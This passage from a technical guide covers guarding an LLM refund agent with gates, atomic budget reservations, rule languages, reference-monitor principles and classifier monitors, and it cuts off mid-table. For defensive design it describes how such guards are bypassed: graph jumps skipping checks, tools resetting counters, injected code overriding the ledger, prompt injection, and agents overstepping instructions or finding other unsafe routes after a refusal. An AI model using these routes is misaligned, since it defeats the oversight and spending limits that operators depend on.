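        args = parse_refund(call)
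        order = shop.find_order(args.order, customer=run.customer)
        check_rules(args, order)
        key = refund_key(run.complaint, order, args.item)
        earlier = ledger.reserve(key, run, args.amount)
    except Exception as error:
        return answer(call, "refused", safe_reason(error))

    if earlier:
        return answer(call, earlier.status)

    try:
        status = provider.refund(key, order.payment_method, args.amount)
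        ledger.record(key, status)
    except Exception:
        status = "unknown"
    return answer(call, status)
```

The gate handles errors differently in the two `try` blocks. An error in the first block occurs before any request has left the shop, so the gate can safely refuse the refund. It fails closed, so an order database outage blocks even refunds that would have been fine. An error in the second block may occur after the provider has paid, so the gate reports the outcome as unknown.

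*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) applies the same principle to a gate for shell commands, file operations and network requests. The gate returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. If the checking code raises an exception or can't reach the language model it consults, the verdict is review, and the action doesn't run until a person or a second policy has decided. Yang wrote 13 regression tests for this behaviour, which is sensible because developers rarely see a gate fail in ordinary use.

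The gate also has to run the action with the exact values it checked. If it approves an amount of "1,000" as one euro and the payment code reads the same text as a thousand, the check is useless. The code above therefore passes `args.amount` to the provider, never the model's original text.

### Where to put the check

A developer can place the check on an edge of the graph, in a separate node, in a wrapper around every tool call, or inside the tool. Each place leaves some paths open:

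| Place | What it covers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| routing function after `model` | replies that leave `model` by that edge | jumps and other edges into `tools`, direct calls to the tool's function |
| `gate` node before `tools` | replies that pass through `gate` | the same |
| wrapper around every tool call | every call that the wrapped tool node runs | a second tool node without the wrapper, direct calls to the function |
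| inside `issue_refund` | every caller of that function | any other code that can reach the payment provider |

The first two depend on the path control takes through the graph, and a node can set which node runs next. Suppose a developer adds a node that prepares routine refunds, writes the tool call itself, and returns a `Command` that leads straight to `tools`. This skips the routing function after `model`, along with the check inside it.

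A `Command` can also fail to stop the next node from running because, according to LangChain, it adds an edge and leaves the current node's fixed edges in place. In the LangChain forum thread *Tool function return Command with goto variable cause parallel running*, a tool sent control to one node while a fixed edge led from the tool node to another, and both ran in parallel. A reply in a second thread, *Is Command on JS/TS langgraph?*, confirms that jumping to END doesn't cancel fixed edges.

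If the developer draws a fixed edge from `gate` to `tools`, the graph follows it even when `gate` finds a forbidden refund and returns a jump to END, so the refund still goes out. LangChain advises developers to use either fixed edges or dynamic routing for a node, not both.

A routing function is also too coarse for many decisions. If a reply contains a permitted lookup and a forbidden refund, the function can send the whole reply to `tools` or send it elsewhere. It could use LangGraph's `Send` to start a separate visit to `tools` for each permitted call, but the refused call would still need a response. A `gate` node can remove the refund and add a refusal. `tools` then reads the reply from the shared state after the superstep ends. LangGraph's message list lets a node replace a message by its ID, so a node running in parallel with `gate` could change the reply after the check.

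The wrapper has no such gap because it runs immediately before the tool does, however control reached the tool node. It receives the tool call and the function that executes it, so it can control whether the call runs. This makes it a good place for rules that apply to all tools. Rules about money belong inside `issue_refund` as well, because the cleanup job and other ordinary code may call that function without going through a tool node.

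The assistant can bypass even a check inside `issue_refund` if it has a general tool for web requests and can find the payment provider's access token. The safest place for the check is a separate service that alone holds the token, which also makes the counter harder to tamper with.

### Four refunds at once

Suppose a run has already made two refunds, the cap is three, and the model's next reply requests four more. The tool node runs them in parallel. A gate that first reads the count, then pays, then increases the count can let all four through:

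| | Separate check and count | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Count before | 2 | 2 |
| Refund A | reads 2, pays | raises the count to 3, pays |
| Refund B | reads 2, pays | refused |
| Refund C | reads 2, pays | refused |
| Refund D | reads 2, pays | refused |
| Refunds in the run | 6 | 3 |

Each check in the middle column is correct by itself. The gate read an accurate count of two, but that count was out of date by the time the gate made the payment.

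LangGraph's state can't solve this, because each of the four parallel calls reads the count from before the superstep. If each call returns an update of one and the slot adds the updates together, the state shows the correct total of six, but only after the superstep, when the money has already gone.

An atomic reservation combines the check and the increase into one operation that no other request can interrupt. In a database, `ledger.reserve` could do the following in a single transaction:

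```
lock the totals for this run and for this customer today
if the ledger has a record with this key: return that record
if refunds in this run + 1 > 3: refuse
if euros for this customer today + amount > 200: refuse
add a record with this key, the amount and the status "requested"
unlock
```

The lock is necessary because, at the default settings of many databases, two transactions can both count two refunds before either adds a third. Both caps should be checked in the same transaction, because otherwise a refund could use up one of the run's three allowed refunds and then fail the daily cap.

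The totals also have to be in a store that all runs share. A lock inside one process would handle the four parallel refunds, but not a customer who opens two chats on different servers. If that customer has received 180 euros today and asks for 20 in each chat, both runs could read the total as 180 and pay, bringing it to 220. With a shared lock on the customer's daily total, the second request waits briefly and is then refused because the total is already 200.

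The gate releases the lock before it contacts the payment provider. If it held the lock during the payment, a provider that took a minute to respond would block every other refund to that customer. Releasing the lock early is safe because the reserved 20 euros count toward the cap while the payment is in progress.

Only the first of the four refunds to reach the database succeeds. If their amounts differ, the customer might get 5 euros for a missing cable instead of 60 for a broken lamp. The gate can at least make the result repeatable by reserving in the order the model wrote the calls.

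### Retries and unknown outcomes

A reservation needs a rule for when it ends. The ledger already contains one record per refund, with the statuses "requested", "paid" and "rejected" from the staged stop, so the gate can compute both totals from the records:

| What happened | Status | Counts toward the caps |
|---|---|---|
| The provider paid | paid | yes |
| The provider rejected the refund | rejected | no |
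| The request timed out | requested | yes, until the outcome is known |
| The gate crashed before or after sending | requested | yes, until the outcome is known |

Marking a record as rejected releases its budget, and doing so twice changes nothing.

A reservation should be released only after the provider confirms that it rejected the request. Releasing it automatically after, say, ten minutes would stop a crashed run from using up the customer's allowance, but it could also allow too many refunds. Suppose the limit is three, two refunds have succeeded, and the third has timed out. If a timer releases the third reservation, the gate allows another refund, and if the provider then completes the delayed one, the run has made four. If the provider has no record of the key, the request may still be on its way, so the cleanup job should leave the reservation in place and open a case for an employee.

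Retries can make the count too high or too low, depending on whether they happen outside or inside the gate. Without keys, a retry outside the gate makes a new reservation for every attempt, so a single refund with three attempts would use up the run's whole allowance. A retry inside the gate makes all three attempts under one reservation. If the provider paid each time and only the confirmations were lost, three reserved refunds could become nine payments.

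The idempotency key prevents both errors if the ledger and the provider both use it. A repeated refund call then returns the existing record's status, even after an "unknown" result. The response should include the recorded amount, because the repeated call may contain a different one.

By default, LangChain's tool-retry add-on returns an error message to the model after its last failed attempt. If a refund times out, the payment may still have gone through, but the model may tell the customer that nothing was paid because it received an error. The developer should leave `issue_refund` out of the add-on's list of tools and put any retries inside the gate.

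### Three languages for rules

In the pseudocode, `check_rules` is ordinary Python. That works for three tools, but a company with a hundred may want rules that people can read and edit without changing the rest of the program. Researchers have designed several languages for such rules, which differ mainly in how much of the run a rule can refer to.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build a rule from a trigger, conditions and an enforcement. The refund cap would look like this:

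```
rule @cap_refunds
trigger issue_refund
check
    run_has_three_refunds
enforce
    stop
end
```

In an AgentSpec rule, the trigger is a proposed action, a change of state or the end of the agent's task. The conditions are functions that return true or false. If all of them return true, the rule applies its enforcement, which can stop the agent, ask the user, start a prepared action, or ask the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec has no built-in way to count events or check their order, so the developer has to write the condition `run_has_three_refunds` in Python. The rule is easy to read, but its correctness depends on this Python code, which the rule doesn't show.

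Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has built-in rules about order. This one requires the assistant to look up an order before refunding it:

```
Before(issue_refund(order = o1), True,
       lookup_order(order = o2), o1 == o2)
```

Agent-C keeps a list of the tool calls so far and adds the proposed call to it. It then gives the list and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Agent-C allows the call only if the solver confirms that some continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules, so it refuses the call if the solver runs out of time.

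Agent-C runs this check while the model is generating its reply. With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can discard the forbidden call and regenerate from the start of the tool's name. Commercial providers don't expose these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again. After a fixed number of failures, it issues a harmless tool call that carries an error message. The run then continues, so the guard still needs a limit on model calls.

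Rules in Agent-C can also read the shop's data through functions that the tool's developer supplies. One example in the paper requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The same mechanism could enforce the cap of three refunds, although none of the rule forms in the paper counts calls. It would not prevent the race, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. The language also can't refer to the immediately next step, so a rule can't require the confirmation email to directly follow a refund.

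In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues use permissions for each tool and its arguments. Leaving out the part that tells the gate what to do after a refusal, a permission for the kettle would be:

```
allow issue_refund when { order == "1182", amount <= 40 }
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call take precedence. Because a condition refers only to the arguments of the current call, a rule that allows one 40-euro refund for a kettle would also allow ten, and Progent can't require a lookup before the refund.

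Writing such permissions by hand for every customer is impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the run continues. An SMT solver compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it. The model could withdraw the refund permission after the third refund, but the limit would then depend on the model, and four parallel refunds could pass before the update.

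For the refund assistant, the differences come down to this:

| Rule | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund at most 40 euros on order 1182 | Python condition | built in | built in |
| look up an order before refunding it | Python condition | built in | no |
| at most 3 refunds per run | Python condition | function that reads the shop's data | no |
| send a confirmation after a refund | can start the email when the agent finishes | can report that it is missing at the end | no |

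None of these rule forms reserves budget. A shop that uses one of the languages still needs `ledger.reserve` for its caps.

### How well the three systems worked

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C and AgentSpec on the same tasks, which come from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The tests comprised 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A third guard, DynaGuard, asks another language model whether each call complies with the policy. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent, the averages over three trials were:

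| Guard | Retail: followed policy | Retail: completed within policy | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed within policy | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 |
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 |

Both rule languages clearly beat the unguarded agent and the judging model. Agent-C completed more retail tasks than AgentSpec, but slightly fewer airline tasks with this model, and it took 44% longer than running with no guard. Its perfect score for following the policy is partly by design, because it blocks every call that breaks one of its rules. The score doesn't show that those rules capture everything in the written policy. AgentSpec's score also depends on how well a competing team translated the policy into AgentSpec's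 rule language.

The gains were smaller with stronger models. On ordinary retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 93% of the time without a guard, and Agent-C raised its completion rate from 76.5% to 80.5%. The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement, from 77.4% to 100% compliance, because it includes tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules. In 17 such retail tasks, Sonnet carried out the harmful request 5 times without a guard and never with Agent-C. In one of the 17, the customer tried to divert a refund to a different payment account.

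Prompting again from scratch is the only option for commercial models. With the smaller Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, it used about 600 output tokens per call to the agent instead of 359, and task completion fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

Wang and colleagues evaluated AgentSpec on different kinds of agent, including a coding agent given 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They wrote the coding agent's rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper claims over 90%, which fits if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code lacked the requested flaw, leaving 333 of 364. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, as a user would, and let 58 through as harmless.

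For a household robot agent, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced completion of safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%, and checking them added only milliseconds of delay. These results are good for known risks, but they are weak evidence about risks the rule writers hadn't foreseen, because the rules and the tests came from the same lists.

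Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. They report that Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The baseline was the same agent without a defence, and gpt-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. According to the paper, the agent was about as useful with Progent as without it.

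In these tests, an automatic approver accepted every proposed expansion of the policy, to simulate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates came from the policies that the model wrote. Even the first policy, written before the agent had read any outside data, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool result could cause the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver's comparison guards against such bad updates by sending them for approval, but this helps only if the approver can refuse.

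Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. However, Progent makes an extra model call after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs an update, and it may make a second to write the update. The guard should count these calls toward the run's budget too.

### When a fixed rule is too rigid

A fixed rule will sometimes refuse a refund that a sensible employee would grant. If a delivery ruins a 260-euro order, the daily cap of 200 euros prevents the assistant from refunding it in full. The agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something worse. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

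That finding rests on a single study, and Agent-C increased completion within policy on tasks from the same benchmark. So refusals don't always stop an agent from completing its tasks, but developers have to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions. The wording of a refusal may also matter. Progent's default message tells the model to try other tools or arguments, which helps after a mistyped order number. Once the cap is reached, the message should instead tell the model that no further refund is possible and to close the case.

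Letting a person decide the exceptions can make rules less rigid. LangChain's human-in-the-loop add-on pauses a run so that someone can approve, edit or reject a tool call. It needs a checkpointer, and by default it pauses once for each model reply, though it can also pause for each call. This option is useful because a gate that could only block would have refused all 58 harmless programs in AgentSpec's test.

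Approval can take hours, and in that time another run may use up the customer's budget. After the employee responds, the gate should therefore repeat the whole check, including any values the employee has edited, and only then make the reservation. For the ruined order, the employee can raise this customer's limit for the day to 260 euros, and the gate then checks the payment against the new limit. This is safer than an approval that skips the gate, because the payment still appears in the ledger. A run with a ten-minute limit can't wait for hours, so it should save its state and end, then continue after the approval with what remains of the complaint's budget.

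People are a weak check if they have to review too many requests. An employee who sees two hundred a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably stop reading them. The gate should send people only the uncertain cases and refuse the rest automatically.

A language model can also judge the exceptions. LangChain has a beta feature that uses a model to estimate the probability that a call is risky or unauthorised, and blocks the call if the probability is 0.5 or more. Such a judge can consider circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for. But DynaGuard's results on τ-bench are a reason not to rely on a judge alone, and the judge may read the same manipulative text as the agent. A shop that uses one should only let it add refusals, so that a mistaken approval can't lift the caps.

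The gate can substitute a safer action instead of refusing the original one. AgentTrust suggests less dangerous commands, such as giving other users permission to read a file but not to change it. For refunds, asking an employee for approval is usually better than paying part of the amount. If the model requests 60 euros and the gate pays only the 20 left under the limit, the tool's result must include the amount paid, or the model will email the customer that 60 euros are on the way.

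The developer can also design narrower tools, which need fewer rules. `issue_refund` lets the model choose an amount. A `refund_item` tool could accept only an order and an item, while ordinary code takes the price, the customer and the payment method from the shop's records. The model could no longer refund too much for an item or send the money to the wrong account, and the gate would need only the caps and a check that the item is eligible. A partial refund would require a second tool or an employee.

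Replacing a general tool with narrower ones works particularly well for `send_email`, because rules about free text are hard to write. A tool that sends a fixed confirmation to the address on the order can't reveal another customer's data or promise money the shop hasn't paid. It also can't answer an unusual question, so the shop may also want to keep the general email tool and have an employee approve each message before it goes out.

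## Keeping the guard independent of the model

A correct refund cap is useless if a tool can reset its counter or if the assistant can reach the payment provider without going through the gate. Computer scientists worked on the same problem in the 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and could each run their own programs on it.

### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined how the US Air Force could keep secrets on a computer whose users did not all have clearance for them. The main threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. Anderson's proposal was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

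- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson counts any programs allowed to skip the check as part of the security mechanism, so those programs must also be tamper-proof and small. The size limit matters because nobody can know whether the monitor works in every case without analyzing it completely.

Anderson's example is the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with this protection switched off, even when acting for a user's program. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to check completely, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

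The refund assistant has the same problem if its gate runs in the same process as LangGraph, LangChain and every package they import, because all of that code can access the gate's memory. All of it is therefore part of the guard by Anderson's reasoning, and nobody at the shop has checked it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In the shop, the cleanup job, the restart script and the page where employees issue refunds therefore all have to go through the gate.

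Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If an employee lowers a customer's cap at noon, a run that read the old cap at 11:59 should not keep using it.

### Five places for the refund cap

The shop could put its daily cap of 200 euros in any of these places:

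| Where the cap is | What the model or a customer's text can do | What tool code can do | Added delay | Information available to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | ignore or contradict the cap | return text that contradicts it | a few more tokens per model call | the whole conversation |
| node in the graph | change the counter, if a tool copies model text into the state | change the counter | one superstep | the graph's state |
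| wrapper in the agent's process | choose the arguments | replace the wrapper | very little | the call, the state and the shop's databases |
| separate refund service | choose the arguments | send requests, but not change the counts | a network round trip | the request and whatever the service looks up |
| quota at the payment provider | choose the amount | use up the quota | none | amounts, payment accounts and dates |

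A graph can also have paths that bypass a check in a node, as described in the previous section. That section suggested a separate service that alone holds the provider's access token. This service protects the counts only if its database also refuses connections from the agent.

The service also can't rely on information about a request that comes from the agent's process. If that process supplies the run's identifier, code inside it can avoid the cap by inventing a new run after every third refund. The service should issue the identifier itself and confirm the customer's login with the shop's login system. Tool code that takes over the process can still request refunds for that customer, but the caps will apply to them.

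Checking requests outside the model adds little delay. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), the model proposes a structured request with a justification, and a separate control plane compares the request with the true state of the system before executing it. This added a median of 12.4 milliseconds in a prototype for cloud infrastructure. He and Yu cite 53 milliseconds for another system that authorises tool calls in advance. Even that delay would add only 0.16 seconds to the three tool calls in the kettle case.

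In He and Yu's benchmark, policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe requests, and a check that each request matched its justification caught the rest. They were testing their own prototype. Their safety guarantee also assumes that every change to the system goes through the control plane. A developer has to ensure this in each deployment, for example by finding every program that holds a copy of the payment token.

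A shared service can also go down, and if the gate fails closed, nobody gets a refund until the service comes back.

A quota at the payment provider works even if the shop's own service has a bug. If the provider lets the shop limit an access token to refunds totalling 5,000 euros a day, a faulty gate can lose at most that much a day through the token. In the PocketOS case from the first section, a token limited to its intended function would have blocked the deletion, whatever the agent had read. But the provider can't easily enforce the cap of 200 euros per customer, because a customer may have paid with two different cards.

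A check further from the agent usually has less information. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks it. Both actions are ordinary by themselves. A fixed rule could prevent the leak only with a blanket restriction, such as no network access, which Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off quickly.

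*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. A check of the plan can reject a visit during rest hours, but only a later check of the building can find that one room is closed for a medical procedure.

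The position paper is about robots as much as software, but its point also applies to the shop. The conversation shows what the customer asked for, the ledger shows what the shop has already paid today, and only the provider can tell whether the customer's card still accepts refunds. A sensible arrangement therefore puts the caps in the refund service, a rough limit on the daily total at the provider, and rules that depend on the conversation in a wrapper.

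### Counters in the graph's state

Developers often keep counters in the graph's state because it is convenient, even though any node can overwrite them. Tools can do so too, because according to LangChain, the `Command` that a tool returns can update the state as well as choose the next node. Suppose the refund assistant has a tool for saving notes about a case, which in simplified form does this:

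```python
def save_note(name, value):
    return Command(update={name: value})
```

If the model calls this tool with the name `llm_calls` and the value 0, it resets its own limit. This could happen by accident if the model gives its note a name that a counter already uses.

The count can still fall even if the slot adds each update to the old value instead of replacing it. A tool can return −10, and LangGraph's `Overwrite` bypasses the addition and replaces the value. LangChain mentions retry counters that must clear between attempts as a use for such resets, so code that breaks a limit may look normal. Resuming from an older checkpoint would presumably restore the older count too, although the payments made since then remain.

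A developer might instead compute the count from the message history, for example by counting the model's replies. Summarisation can make this count useless because it removes older replies from the history. The summarisation add-on mentioned earlier runs just before a model call, according to LangChain's *Agent Architecture*. By default, it replaces all but the last 20 messages with a summary.

Suppose the limit is 12 model calls, summarisation starts at 22 messages, and every reply requests one lookup. Each round then adds two messages, the reply and the result:

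| Before model call | Messages | Replies in the history | Replies after summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 10 | no summary yet |
| 12 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 13 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 23 | 11 | 10 |

The count never reaches 12, so the run never stops. A refund cap can fail the same way. If a run makes three refunds and then ten rounds of lookups, the summary replaces the refund calls in the history, so a gate that counts them there would allow three more. These failures are inferred from how summarisation works, not taken from reported incidents.

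LangChain's context-editing add-on removes less. By default, it replaces all but the three most recent tool results with "[cleared]" once a conversation exceeds 100,000 tokens. A gate that reads the edited history could still count the refunds, but it could no longer add up amounts from the cleared results.

The effect of summarisation on LangChain's own call limiters is less clear, because LangChain's guide doesn't specify whether they store a running count or count messages. A thread limit on tool calls needs a checkpointer, which suggests that the count is part of the saved state. Developers who rely on these limiters should test them with summarisation switched on.

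The recursion limit is a setting outside the state. An environment variable or the configuration passed with each run can change it. If the shop's web server copies configuration from a customer's request into the run, the customer can choose the limit.

The shop avoids these problems by keeping its counts in the refund ledger and a similar record of model calls, which the graph can't write to directly. The state can still include a copy of the counts to show the model how much budget is left, as long as the guard never reads that copy.

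### Tools that run code

An outside ledger protects the counts, but a tool that runs arbitrary code can attack the program that uses them. Suppose the assistant has a tool that runs Python inside the agent's process to calculate partial refunds. The model, perhaps following instructions in a customer's email, could run this:

```python
import refunds
refunds.ledger.reserve = lambda *args: None
```

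The gate from the previous section treats `None` as meaning that the refund is new and within the caps, so it would pay every refund that passes the other rules without counting any of them. This attack fails with a separate refund service, because the function that reserves budget is in another process.

LangChain's shell tool lets the model run commands that, by default, have full access to the host machine. A command may be able to read the payment token in a settings file, alter the checkpoint database, or edit the gate's source code before the next restart. These are again inferences from the tool's access. LangChain describes the default as best for trusted environments where the agent already runs in a container or virtual machine. It also offers a setting that starts a separate Docker container for each run.

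Two other protections don't help much here. The shell tool can remove secrets from a command's output before the model reads it, but by then the command has run and may have sent them elsewhere. According to LangChain, persistent shell sessions don't yet work with human-in-the-loop interrupts, so the developer can't rely on an employee to approve each command.

The developer should assume that a tool that runs code can do anything its operating-system account can. That account should therefore have no access to the ledger, the payment token or the guard's files. The supervisor that ends runs after ten minutes also needs a different account, or a command run by the tool could kill it. Testing this separation is worthwhile, because AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents in misconfigured tests had reached real systems.

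Tools from other companies raise a related problem, since the shop may not know what they do. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description mentions only that it writes a file. Its code also sends the file's length to a metrics service. Their design treats both the language model and the server that runs the tools as untrusted:

1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as network requests and file changes.
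2. The tool's developers put a small sandbox around each effect, which checks the actual file or address at runtime.
3. The analysis also rejects any tool whose code might change the sandbox's configuration.
4. A policy engine on the user's side decides whether to allow each call, and sends the sandbox its rules for that call.

The server therefore can't simply declare its own tools safe. The user's side still needs proof that the server runs the code that the program analysed, and the design doesn't cover manipulation of the server's operating system. Adam and colleagues report preliminary experiments with one real tool server, so it is too early to say how well the design works in general.

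### A second model as a check

Some rules take judgement to apply, such as a rule that emails must not promise something the shop can't deliver. A second language model can check actions against these rules. But no one can analyse a large language model completely, so it doesn't meet Anderson's third requirement. It makes sense to use it as an additional check, alongside code that enforces the limits.

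LangChain's version is `AutoModeMiddleware`, the beta feature from the previous section that blocks calls with an estimated risk of 0.5 or higher. The developer lists the tools to check, and the agent receives an error message in place of a blocked call's result. A developer can judge whether 0.5 is a good threshold by measuring the errors it produces.

Tools that aren't on the list run without a check. If a developer lists `issue_refund` and `send_email` and a colleague later adds `issue_store_credit`, the new tool can give away money unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the opposite default, where the system refuses anything that isn't explicitly permitted. A mistake then tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly. The shop can do this with a few lines of start-up code that raise an error if any tool is missing from both the checked list and a short list of harmless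 tools.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more elaborate check for its coding agent. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project don't go through it. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether to block any other action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a deletion. Without the tool results, malicious text in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly.

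Without the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier lacks some context. If the user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

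The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first stage flagged:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | blocked 8.5% of harmless calls | blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | missed 6.6% | missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | missed 1.8% | missed 5.7% |

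The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The equivalent in the shop would be a judge that treats a customer's "please sort this out" as permission to refund three other orders.

Anthropic also limits how often an agent can try again. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the model and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is available. The refund assistant's guard could use the same rule alongside its limit on model calls.

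### When two checks miss the same violation

Adding a check reduces misses only if either check can block an action by itself. Anthropic's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false blocks but lets more violations through.

Suppose the shop has two checks, either of which can refuse a refund, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same violation in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But two language models that read the same persuasive email may well make the same mistake. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each check's misses has a common cause that defeats both, and the remaining misses are independent. If each check misses a share *q* of violations, then:

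```
missed by both = βq + ((1 - β)q)²
```

For two checks that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Violations missed by both |
|---|---|
| none | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| all | 10% |

If half the misses have a common cause, adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the combined miss rate only from 5.3% to about 5.0%. Keeping two checks but halving the share of misses with a common cause, from 50% to 25%, lowers the rate to 3.1%. Making the two checks more different is therefore better than adding another of the same kind.

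For the shop's checks, common causes could include:

- both judges using the same language model, or reading the same customer email
- both checks using the same wrong price from the order database
- both checks running in one process that a tool can alter

The provider's quota shares few of these causes with a judging model, because it counts euros and doesn't process text. Anthropic also tries to separate its checks. A probe scans tool results for malicious instructions before the agent reads them, and the classifier never receives those results. An attack therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and produce an action that the classifier accepts. This separation should reduce common causes of failure, but Anthropic's post gives no figure for how often attacks pass both checks.

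The calculation is different when each layer has a separate job and all of them have to work. Bensalem and colleagues use a bound for this case that doesn't assume the layers fail independently. If each of three layers has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 97%, because the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their failure rates. Adding layers of this kind covers more risks, but each one adds its own chance of failure.

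### The case for guards inside the agent's context

A guard can also add a warning or a reminder of the rules to the text the agent reads. The added text can prevent a bad action before the agent proposes it. It can also help in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and the agent can apply it with the whole conversation available. If a customer writes "don't email me before Friday, I'm in hospital", the model can follow that request immediately, while a gate would need a rule for that customer and date.

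Anthropic's probe is a guard of this kind. When a tool result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and return to what the user asked for. The refusal messages similarly include an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another way after a mistaken refusal, so it needs one more attempt but can still finish the task. Guards outside the model that only refuse can do badly, as in the τ-bench study from the previous section, where blocked agents found other unsafe routes.

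These are good reasons to put guidance in the context, but they don't make it an enforceable limit. A model that malicious text has already misled still has to decide whether to believe the warning. Anthropic uses the classifier as a second layer because an attack that takes over the agent might otherwise succeed.

Guidance can also disappear during a long conversation. By default, LangChain's summarisation add-on passes at most 4,000 tokens of the old messages to the model that writes the summary. If the customer's request not to be emailed before Friday falls outside those 4,000 tokens, the summary can't include it. The shop can let the model apply the request at first, but ordinary code should also save the date, and `send_email` should refuse messages to that customer until then.

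### Who may change the limits

A guard is independent of the model only if its configuration is too. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that determining whether someone can read a file requires checking whether they have permission now, whether they can change the permission, and whether they can change who is allowed to change it.

The same applies to the 200-euro cap. The refund assistant may have no access to the number, but suppose the shop also uses a coding agent that can edit the guard's repository, and every change goes live automatically. A customer could then file a bug report claiming that the cap should be 2,000 euros, and the coding agent might make the change. The shop can prevent this by requiring a developer other than the author to approve each change before it goes live.

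People also loosen guards for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created their own rule allowing certain shell commands. Most of these rules were broad, with 5% of users allowing every shell command and another 43% allowing interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests, so it is understandable that many stopped wanting to see them.

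Anthropic's auto mode drops a list of broad permission rules that would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the list is incomplete. By default, the classifier also has instructions to block an agent that tries to change its own permissions. The classifier misses some violations, so it is safer to store the configuration where the agent's account cannot write.

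For the refund assistant, the shop could divide control like this:

| Setting | Who can change it | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
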